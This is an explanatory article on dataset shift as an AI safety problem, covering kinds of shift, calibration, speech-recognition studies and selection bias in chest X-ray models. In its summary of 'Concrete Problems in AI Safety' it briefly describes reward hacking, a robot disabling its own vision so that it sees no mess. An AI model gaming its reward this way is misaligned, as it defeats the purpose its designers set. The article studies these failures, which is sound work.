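# Dataset shift as a safety problem: why models fail, and stay confident, when deployment data change

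## What is dataset shift, and which kinds are there?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail is used to sort this year's, or a diagnostic model trained on patients at one hospital is used to score patients at another. Such differences can make a model less accurate while the probabilities it gives for its answers stay as high as before, so nobody is warned of the drop in accuracy. Researchers have written about the problem under various names for decades, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) included it among the practical safety problems of AI.

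### What training assumes

Most of the models in question learn from pairs: an input x, such as an email or a chest X-ray, and the correct answer y. For a language model, x can be a question and y the right reply. The developer picks a loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and then searches for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n pairs at hand:

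(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The developer cares about the expected loss on cases the model has yet to see, and uses the average loss as an estimate of it. The estimate is good if the n pairs are independent draws from a single distribution and future cases come from that distribution too. This training distribution, p0(x, y), gives the probability of every combination of input and correct answer. With enough draws, the average loss of a given model settles close to its expected loss under p0.

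In use, the cases come from the deployment distribution, p*(x, y), which does not appear in the formula above. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe the problem in terms of two risks: training lowers the expected loss under the training distribution, but users face the expected loss under the deployment distribution.

Dataset shift occurs when p0(x, y) and p*(x, y) differ. The definition comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the first book on the subject. Many authors call it "distribution shift".

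Under such a broad definition, dataset shift has no general solution. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture at MIT, Kellis asks his students to imagine the worst case, a deployment distribution that flips every label. A model that made no errors under p0 would then be wrong every time. Coping with a shift therefore requires an assumption about what has stayed the same, and the usual kinds of shift are defined by such assumptions.

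### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. In the other split, p(y) is how common each class is, and p(x|y) describes what members of a class look like. The input need not determine the answer, since two patients with identical records can have different illnesses. Much of the older theory assumed that it does, but *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops that assumption to allow for hidden causes and labeling errors.

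**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's term for an input variable. Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2009 book, gives the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk that goes with a given habit, so a model that had learned the right risk for every habit would need no correction. The danger is that the model may have learned the risk badly for habits that were rare in the training data.

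**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka describes a spam filter trained on equal amounts of spam and ordinary mail, then deployed where one message in ten is spam. The wording of spam hasn't changed, but the probability that a given message is spam has, and Bayes' rule gives the new value. Suppose the filter correctly gave a message a 90% chance of being spam in training. Because the training classes were equal in size, the wording of that message must be nine times as common in spam as in ordinary mail. In deployment, ordinary messages outnumber spam nine to one, so the two factors cancel and the true probability is 50%, but the filter still reports 90%.

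**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input calls for a different answer. Kellis gives a new medical treatment as one possible cause. A patient record that once indicated an early death may now indicate a good chance of recovery.

In the spam example, label shift also changes p(y|x), from 90% to 50% for that one message. Read literally, these definitions make every label shift that matters a concept shift too. It is more useful to ask whether the new class frequencies explain the whole change in p(y|x). If they do, only the frequencies need replacing, because what the model learned about each class still holds. Otherwise, the model also has to learn something new about the classes themselves.

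### An untidy vocabulary

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, for cases in which the inputs have one density in the observed data and another where the predictions count. "Dataset shift" arrived with the book of 2009, which grew out of a workshop three years earlier. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, then went through the literature and found "concept drift", "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points" all in use for roughly one idea. They also found a definition of covariate shift under which p(y|x) changes, the reverse of the usual one. (A co-author of that definition, Nitesh Chawla, is also a co-author of the survey.)

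Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed the name "prior probability shift" for what most people now call label shift, and "concept shift" to replace "concept drift". In their scheme, covariate shift can occur only where the inputs causally determine the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the answer causally determines the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Others leave out this causal condition. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), for example, defines the same three kinds using only the two factorisations, and calls the difference between covariate and label shift "subtle".

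The survey defines label shift inconsistently. Its formal definition is a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed, but its closing summary holds p(y|x) fixed instead. Raschka uses the second definition, and so does *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025). That definition does not describe a separate kind of shift. The frequency of a class is the average of p(y|x) over all inputs, so if p(y|x) stays fixed, p(y) can change only if p(x) changes, which is covariate shift. Liu and colleagues also use the equations of covariate shift to define "individual selection bias". Because the terms vary, the factor an author holds fixed is a better guide to the kind of shift than the name.

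### Cases that fit none of the three

Storkey's chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describes a fourth kind of shift, domain shift, in which the way cases are recorded changes but the cases themselves do not. The observed input is x = f(x₀), where x₀ is an underlying description of the case, which stays the same, and f is the recording process, which changes. This happened in 2015, when American hospitals moved from one edition of the international list of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to the next, ICD-10. For a model that predicts later illness from those codes, the inputs changed completely, although the patients and their prospects stayed the same. This is not label shift, because p(y) has not changed, or concept shift, because no illness has changed its course. Covariate shift is also a poor description, because p(y|x) cannot "stay the same" for a code that did not exist in the training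 data. Translating the new codes back does not fully solve the problem, since, as Kellis points out, the two lists do not match one to one.

The line between covariate shift and domain shift is not sharp either. A vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night is a standard example of covariate shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it as one. But Storkey lists changes in lighting under domain shift. Both classifications seem defensible, because the night pictures are new inputs and also a new recording of the same streets.

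Source component shift, another of Storkey's categories, is a change in how much of the data comes from each source. It can change p(y|x) even when the sources themselves stay the same. Suppose a retailer buys one product from two factories, that 2% of factory A's units and 10% of factory B's are defective, and that nobody can tell the units apart by looking. If A supplies 80% of the stock, a unit has a 3.6% chance of being defective. If the shares swap but the defect rates don't change, the chance rises to 8.4% for a unit that looks exactly the same. This is formally a concept shift, but it is caused by a change in the mixture, and it would become a covariate shift if the model's inputs included which factory made each unit.

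Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they considered them rarer and impossible to solve. The claim that they are rarer looks doubtful, at least in medicine. Kellis lists possible differences between a hospital in Boston and one in San Francisco, including scanners, patients' age, treatment habits and income, and there is no reason to expect these to differ one at a time.

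### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

During deployment, the inputs are available immediately, but the correct answers come late or never. An operator who notices that the inputs have changed often cannot tell from them alone which kind of shift is under way, even though the right response depends on it.

A made-up example shows why. A clinic's model learned from 1,000 patients, of whom 200 had flu. A cough was recorded in 160 of the patients with flu and 80 of the 800 without it, so two thirds of the 240 patients with a cough had flu. Some months later, 450 in every 1,000 patients have a cough, and no test results are available yet. At least three explanations fit that figure exactly.

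| What happened | Kind of shift | Flu cases per 1,000 | Chance that a coughing patient has flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (training data) | none | 200 | 67% |
| A new booking rule brings in more people with coughs | covariate | about 329 | 67% |
| A flu outbreak | label | 500 | 89% |
| Wildfire smoke makes healthy people cough | concept | 200 | 36% |

The model's 67% is right in the first story, too low in the second and far too high in the third. The count of coughs is the same in all three, so a larger sample of unlabelled patients would only make the estimate of 450 more precise.

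Tasche (2023) states that without labels, an analyst cannot distinguish joint distributions that have the same distribution of inputs. To estimate the new class frequencies, the analyst must therefore first restrict the possibilities, usually by assuming either label shift or covariate shift. That choice depends on knowledge of how the data arose. Richer inputs can help, since a flu outbreak would also raise the number of fevers, but using them requires a further assumption about what flu looks like. A harder case is concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. When the inputs determine the answer, Weimer (2019), in *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, calls such a shift unobservable without labels from the new data.

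### Three neighbouring problems

Overfitting also makes a model do worse in use than in training, but it can happen without any change in the data distribution. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training sample. Suppose a model gets 1% of its training pairs wrong, 5% of fresh pairs from p0, and 20% of cases in deployment. The increase from 1% to 5% comes from overfitting, and the usual held-out test set reveals it. The increase from 5% to 20% comes from shift. A held-out set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal this second increase, however large the set is, because it too is drawn from p0.

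Some inputs belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. A classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog", for example, cannot label a photograph of a fox correctly. Foxes have probability zero under p0 and more than zero under p*, so this is dataset shift in the wide sense. It is not label shift as defined above, because that definition relies on the training data to show what each class looks like. Usage varies, however, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift. The common term "out-of-distribution input" covers these inputs and any others of a kind that was absent or very rare in training, such as a cat photographed in the dark, for which "cat" is still the right answer.

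Attackers also cause shift by altering inputs so that the model gets them wrong. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give spam filtering and intrusion detection as examples, and note that an adversary can cause any kind of shift. Attackers search for a model's weak points, which a change of season would hit only by accident, so an error rate measured under ordinary shift is weak evidence of the error rate under attack.

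### Confidence, calibration and ECE

A classifier usually assigns a probability to each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest one. That probability is its confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence.

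With a finite number of predictions nobody can check every level separately. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts N predictions into groups of similar confidence, for instance ten bands of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the groups b. For each group, n_b is the number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence.

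If a model makes 100 predictions, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right, its ECE is zero. Suppose that after a shift it makes another 100 predictions at 90% confidence, but only 60 are right. The ECE is now |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30, and the number of confident errors has risen from 10 to 40. If the model's confidence had also dropped to 60%, the ECE would have stayed at zero. The model would have been just as inaccurate, but users could have seen from its lower confidence that its predictions were less reliable.

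A calibration score therefore describes a model on a particular distribution, and may not hold on another. Because the score uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, a model that is 60% confident and 90% right scores the same 0.30 as the overconfident one, though it is far less dangerous. Averaging within a group can also hide errors that cancel, such as too much confidence about one hospital's patients and too little about another's. Nor does a low score make a model useful. A filter that labels every message ordinary with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero in a mailbox with 10% spam, but never catches any. In a mailbox that is half spam, the same filter has an ECE of 0.40.

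## Why did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treat it as a safety problem?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included dataset shift in its list of safety problems, arguing that the resulting errors can cause accidents because they are silent.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unexpected harm from a system designed for a particular task, which may have been only loosely specified. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, and the paper lists privacy, fairness and security as separate subjects. It also sets superintelligence aside, arguing that discussion of such extreme scenarios tends to become speculative and that ordinary machine learning already offers enough practical problems.

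They name five problems, grouped by where the design goes wrong:

- The designer may write down the wrong objective. This can lead to **negative side effects**, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way to work, or to **reward hacking**, such as a robot disabling its own vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- The designer may have the right objective but be unable to afford frequent checks against it. This is the problem of **scalable oversight**.
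- The objective may be right, but the system may learn from poor data or in a dangerous way. **Safe exploration** concerns harm done while learning, such as a robot trying out a wet mop on an electrical outlet. **Robustness to distributional change** concerns inputs that differ from the training data.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists dataset shift, which it calls distributional change, as one of five unranked problems. Later research gave it little prominence under that name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted 383 safety papers, from searches that ended in November 2023, into eight types of risk, and "non-stationary distributions" was the second rarest. That count probably understates interest in the problem, since the most common type, "noise and outliers", includes work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

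### From changed data to an accident

The argument begins with people. Someone who looks after children for the first time, or flies an aeroplane, will make mistakes. What helps is noticing that one's experience doesn't apply, and Amodei and colleagues call this skill rare even in humans. Their case that machine-learning systems lack it, and that the lack is dangerous, has six steps:

1. The data in use will usually differ from the training data.
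2. The model may do badly on the new data.
3. Its confidence may stay high all the same.
4. Where people review only the doubtful cases, confident errors escape review.
5. Where the system acts without review, it acts on its errors.
6. Where the safety check is itself a trained model, the check may fail silently too.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a speech recogniser that has learned from clean speech. It will do very badly on noisy speech, yet it often assigns high confidence to the wrong words. Some of the six authors had seen this while training recognisers, and they offer no other evidence at that point. In 2016, therefore, the claim about confidence was an informal observation about one kind of model, which they extended to machine learning in general.

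"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives an example of an error that escapes review: a classifier is so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doctor checks every diagnosis below 80% confidence, about 100 in every 1,000. Of the 50 wrong diagnoses, 40 are among those 100, so 10 get through. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and errors rise to 200 per 1,000. If the model's confidence scores look the same as before, the doctor still sees only 100 cases, and at least 100 errors get through even if every case the doctor sees is wrong. If confidence had dropped on the unfamiliar scans, many more would have gone to the doctor. Reviewing them would have taken time, but the hospital would have learned that something had changed.

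Autonomous systems turn errors directly into actions. The cleaning robot might use harsh materials in an office because they worked on factory floors, or try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it encounters one. More seriously, a system that manages a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that one region is short of power and send more there until the grid overloads.

The example of a failing safety check is a vehicle whose vision model must confirm that the route ahead is clear. Engineers add such checks hoping that the main system and the check won't fail together. If a planner produces a bad plan in one case in 100, and the check independently misses one bad plan in 100, a bad plan gets through once in 10,000 cases. But if both learned from similar data, the same unusual input may make both fail, and bad plans could get through as often as once in 100 cases.

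Amodei and colleagues claim only that these things can happen. How often they happen is an empirical question, and the answer matters most for the claim about confidence, because the last three steps depend on that claim.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that the danger from dataset shift would grow as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complex environments. It said speech systems had relatively little potential for harm because they only gave their output to a human user.

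### Two goals and a brittle contract

Amodei and colleagues assume that labelled data are plentiful during training but scarce or absent in deployment. They want the model to perform well often on the deployment distribution, p*, and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

A model can meet the second goal without the first if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. A speech recogniser is more useful still if it gives lower confidence to the words it gets wrong than to those it gets right. If it gave every word 60% confidence and got 60% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its scores which words to check.

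"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares a model to software with a contract. A sorting routine's contract is to put any list of numbers in order, and a programmer can check that the input is a list of numbers. Most machine-learning models have only an implicit contract to perform well if the training and deployment distributions are identical. Amodei and colleagues call this contract "extremely brittle" because the condition is hard to check and rarely holds.

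A better contract would demand less of the world. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise:

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, with E[v|x] = 0

Here w* is the vector of true weights, and the condition on the right means that the noise v averages zero for every input x. We can recover w* from data without knowing anything else about the noise, and these weights give the smallest squared error however much the frequency of the inputs changes. The contract therefore holds under any covariate shift, provided the relation really is a weighted sum and stays the same.

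This is an example of a partially specified model, one of several routes they propose:

- Assume that some part of the distribution, such as p(y|x), has stayed the same, and reweight the training data to match the new inputs.
- Specify only part of the distribution, as in the example above.
- Estimate the model's error rate on new data without labels.
- Train on several distributions, in the hope that the model will also work on another.
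- When an input is too unfamiliar, ask a person, gather more information or fall back on a cautious policy.

### The speech experiment, ten years later

Amodei and colleagues also proposed a challenge: to train a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset (they cite a corpus based on the *Wall Street Journal*) and make it well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy and accented speech. The recogniser could be inaccurate on those sets, but its performance on the original data could not drop. A single method that worked for speech, text and images would have impressed them more.

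Speech recognisers in 2025 and 2026 only partly meet this challenge. Jia and Van hamme (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*. They trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, and tested it on Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection of recordings. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and invented words relative to the number spoken, rose from 4.6% to 45.8%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) for words rose from 1.7% to 23.8%.

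They then added a small network, also trained on audiobooks, that predicts whether each word is correct, using the scores the recogniser gives to candidate words during its search. It cut the ECE to 0.35% on audiobooks but only to 18.6% on Common Voice. In the abstract, they describe calibration as effective on both kinds of data, but in the conclusion they concede that the method fails when training and test conditions differ seriously, which the Common Voice result supports.

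The recogniser's original confidence scores still helped distinguish correct words from wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong word from the Common Voice transcripts, the correct word had the higher score about 79% of the time. The problem was mainly that the scores were too high overall, so a threshold chosen on audiobooks would have let through far too many errors. More data can correct this. When Jia and Van hamme retrained the small network on 20,000 Common Voice recordings, without changing the recogniser, the ECE fell to 2.3%. But the retraining required correct transcripts from the new source, which the 2016 setting assumes are scarce or missing.

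Another approach is to train on so much varied audio that noise is no longer unfamiliar. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on a vast amount of audio from the web. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized version on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. At +10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 they are equal, and at −18 the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech. They counted a token (a word or part of one) as a confident error if it was wrong and had a confidence of at least 70%. They also built a network to detect overconfident tokens and lower their confidence.

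| Speech relative to noise (decibels) | ECE | ECE with correction | Confident errors | Confident errors with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

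Word errors began to rise quickly below 0 decibels, but the uncorrected ECE stayed low until between −5 and −10 decibels. Over that range, Whisper's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy, which was the goal of the 2016 experiment. In heavier noise, confidence no longer tracked accuracy, and more than a fifth of all tokens were confident errors. Huo and colleagues had already removed the most obvious cases of invented text, so these figures leave out some of Whisper's worst output.

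The success in moderate noise may come more from Whisper's training data, since web audio presumably contains plenty of moderate noise, than from any ability to detect unfamiliar input. The correction is also limited by its training data. Huo and colleagues trained it only on heavy noise, where it helps a great deal, but between −5 and 0 decibels it doubles the ECE. They call the harm at middle noise levels mild, which seems like an understatement. Any learned correction has its own training distribution, so dataset shift can affect it too.

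Confidence scores are a weak guide to errors even in ordinary conditions. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) transcribed 90 English recordings with nine speech recognisers, including Whisper and systems from Amazon, Google and IBM. Google's had a word error rate of 24% and an average confidence of 94%. For each transcript, the researchers used the confidence threshold that best separated right words from wrong ones, which a real user could not do. The scores still missed about half of the errors, and about half of the words they flagged were correct. Words that a recogniser leaves out get no score, so confidence cannot reveal them.

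Newer models that answer questions about a recording have similar trouble. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, compared ways of measuring uncertainty in four such models. On open-ended questions, the best measures ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Grace and Wang removed the audio, leaving the models only the question to go on, the measures they tested became an average of ten percentage points worse at detecting errors.

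There is less evidence on accented speech, the other half of the 2016 challenge. Jia and Van hamme used only American-accented recordings from Common Voice. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Tay, Ma and colleagues tested seven recognisers on accents, children's voices, echoes and telephone audio, but they measured errors, not confidence.

Their results do change how much harm a speech system might be expected to do. Short stretches of noise between pieces of English conversation raised the average word error rate from 19.9% to 87.6%. The same treatment of sentences read aloud raised it only from 4.1% to 6.7%, so a test on read speech would have given little warning. For Japanese conversation, the character error rate reached 139%. It can exceed 100% because invented text counts as error. Koenecke and colleagues, as summarised in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), found invented text in about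 1% of Whisper's outputs and judged 38% of those cases harmful. Tay and colleagues point out that voice agents now act on transcripts, so it matters whether a user said "delete" or "delete all". The view that speech systems can do little harm therefore holds when a person reads the transcript first, but not when the transcript triggers an action.

### The objection that organisations cause accidents

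Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that the 2016 list looks for the causes of accidents in the wrong place. They compared three of its five problems, safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, with real cases. Investigators of fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars blamed a poor safety culture and a driver's over-reliance on automation. A lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, concerned customers' private viewing records. "Accident" hardly describes that case, because the risk came from a company's decision about its own interests. Raji and Dobbe conclude that such failures are seldom just technical malfunctions. They want safety researchers to study how engineers build and maintain systems in practice, test their categories against real cases, and give the people affected a say in what counts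 as safe.

Raji and Dobbe did not re-examine reward hacking or distributional change, but one of their cases involves the latter. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to advise on cancer treatment. Because privacy law kept patient records out of reach, the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer. Its approval rested on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, which was too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe discuss this under scalable oversight, but it is also a concept shift, because the same patient now called for a different treatment. The drug can't be why the hospital dropped the project, though they imply it was, because they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 report of the break. The case supports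 both sides, since the right answers changed, but people had also chosen to build a clinical adviser without clinical records.

Amodei and colleagues wrote about poor design and never claimed that it causes most accidents, but this does not answer the criticism. A better reply is that the errors give no warning, and staff can respond only to problems they know about. A hospital with a conscientious review procedure still misses wrong diagnoses if they look as certain as the right ones. On this view, good organisational oversight depends partly on having a model whose confidence falls when it should.

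How much a warning helps depends on what people do with it, so the objection still has some force. In a second experiment, Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while the audio played. Participants reduced the word error rate by 47% without highlighting, 48% with moderate highlighting of low-confidence words, and 45% with heavy highlighting. The differences were not statistically significant. Under moderate highlighting, people were more likely to change a wrong word if it was marked, but the total reduction barely changed, so they may have paid less attention to unmarked errors. A more accurate signal might have helped more, since this one missed so many errors. But however well calibrated a model is, asking for human help only works if someone has the time and means to give it.

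## How does a biased sample mislead a model?

Dataset shift can begin before training, when some cases are more likely than others to enter the training data. Statisticians call this sample selection bias. The amount of harm depends on why those cases were more likely to enter.

### Selection by input, by answer and by both

Suppose a developer wants to use a model on a whole population, with distribution p*(x, y), but only part of that population reaches the training data. Let S be 1 for a case that entered the training data and 0 for one that did not. The training distribution is the distribution of the cases with S = 1, so by Bayes' rule:

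p0(x, y) = p*(x, y) · P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1)

A kind of case that is twice as likely as average to enter is therefore twice as common in training as in the population. For the relation the model is supposed to learn, this gives:

p0(y|x) = p*(y|x) · P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)

**If S depends only on x**, the two probabilities in the last fraction are equal, so p(y|x) is the same in training as in the population. This is covariate shift. For example, a clinic that mostly records patients over 60 has little data on younger patients, but the data it has on them are accurate.

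Bianca Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, examined which learning methods this kind of selection affects. Given unlimited data, some methods depend only on p(y|x), and she included logistic regression among these. Others, such as naive Bayes and decision trees, also depend on p(x), so selection on x changes what they learn. Logistic regression is unaffected only if its formula can express the true relation between x and y. If we fit a straight line to a curve, for example, the line we get depends on where most of the data lie.

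**When S depends only on y**, the result is label shift. If researchers studying a disease that affects one person in 100 recruit 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people, a sick person is 99 times as likely to enter the data as a healthy one. The model's odds of disease are then 99 times too high for the general population. When the model's estimate is 90% (odds of 9 to 1), the true probability is about 8% (odds of 1 to 11). As with the spam filter, anyone who knows the true frequency can correct the estimate.

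**S depends on both.** This case is the most dangerous, because selection can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 1,000 have pneumonia, 1,000 have a broken leg, and the two conditions are independent. A hospital admits everyone who has either condition, plus 600 people with neither who are admitted for other reasons.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
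|---|---|---|---|
| Population, broken leg | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Population, no broken leg | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |
| Hospital, broken leg | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Hospital, no broken leg | 900 | 600 | 60% |

A model trained on the hospital's records would learn that patients without a broken leg are six times as likely to have pneumonia. This pattern is real among inpatients, because those without a broken leg must have been admitted for some other reason, but it doesn't hold in the general population. The statistician Joseph Berkson described this effect in 1946.

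If x and y are unrelated in the population, they stay unrelated in a sample selected on both, provided the chance of entering the sample is one factor that depends only on x multiplied by another that depends only on y. The hospital's admission rule does not have that form, because a second illness adds nothing to the chance of admission for someone who is already certain to be admitted.

James Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, dealt with selection that depends on the answer through influences nobody recorded. Economists see wages only for people who work. Let y be the wage a person could earn, x what the economist knows about that person (education, say) and z what affects the decision to work:

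y = ⟨β, x⟩ + u, observed only if ⟨γ, z⟩ + v > 0

Here β and γ are weights, and u and v are the unrecorded influences. If u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ, u has standard deviation σ and v has variance 1, then the average wage among workers is

E[y | x, z, S=1] = ⟨β, x⟩ + ρσ · λ(⟨γ, z⟩)

where λ(c) is the normal density at c divided by the cumulative probability up to c. It is large for people who were unlikely to work. An ordinary regression on workers omits the second term. If people with little schooling take jobs only when the offer is unusually good, the ones in the sample earn more than their schooling would predict, and education looks less valuable than it is.

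Heckman corrected for this bias by estimating λ for each person and adding it to the regression as another variable. This requires some data on the people who did not work. Developers need similar knowledge of the omitted cases to correct a sample by reweighting it, but they rarely have any when they download a ready-made dataset.

### How the same model can have two error rates

Selection on x can do harm even if it teaches the model nothing false. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the training cases and group B the other 10%. The model gets 5% of group A wrong and 30% of group B. In a held-out test with the same mixture, its error rate is

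0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

In deployment, group A is only 30% of the cases:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%

The error rate has tripled, although the model and its accuracy on each group are unchanged. For the mixtures to differ this much, a member of group A must have been 21 times as likely to enter the training data as a member of group B.

The developer could have found the problem by reporting errors separately for each group, but only if they had recorded which group each case belonged to. The estimate for the smaller group is also less precise. With 100 cases from group B in a test set of 1,000, the developer could tell only that the group's error rate is between about 21% and 39%.

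Training may also have contributed to group B's high error rate. Because the developer minimises the average loss, a change that removes one percentage point of error in group A is worth making if it adds fewer than nine points in group B. If it adds exactly nine, the training average stays the same, but the overall error rate in deployment would rise by six points.

### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

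A model trained to minimise average loss will use any feature that helps, even one unrelated to the task. A biased sample can contain features that help only within that sample. These are called spurious features, and the intact leg in the made-up hospital was one.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the same thing with real X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

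Each model's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH films and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. A model trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone.

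The pooled score is so high because the hospitals' pneumonia rates differ. In nearly three quarters of the pairs that the pooled AUC compares, the film with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by identifying which hospital took each film. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

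A neural network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they went back and looked at the films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital could learn to use differences between departments as a spurious sign of pneumonia.

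To see whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
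| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on pooled films from the same two hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the internal scores were inflated. It is weaker evidence that the shortcut made the models worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere, because the Indiana data had only 39 cases and the uncertainty ranges in the last column overlap widely. In the main experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained on one hospital each. Pooling may well have helped there, but it made the developer's estimate of the model's performance unreliable.

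The predicted probabilities were also inaccurate. A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted and actual risk rise at the same rate. Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai model on NIH films, to 10.4, for the NIH model on Mount Sinai films. Some of the difference between the hospitals was concept shift, because Mount Sinai films were labeled positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

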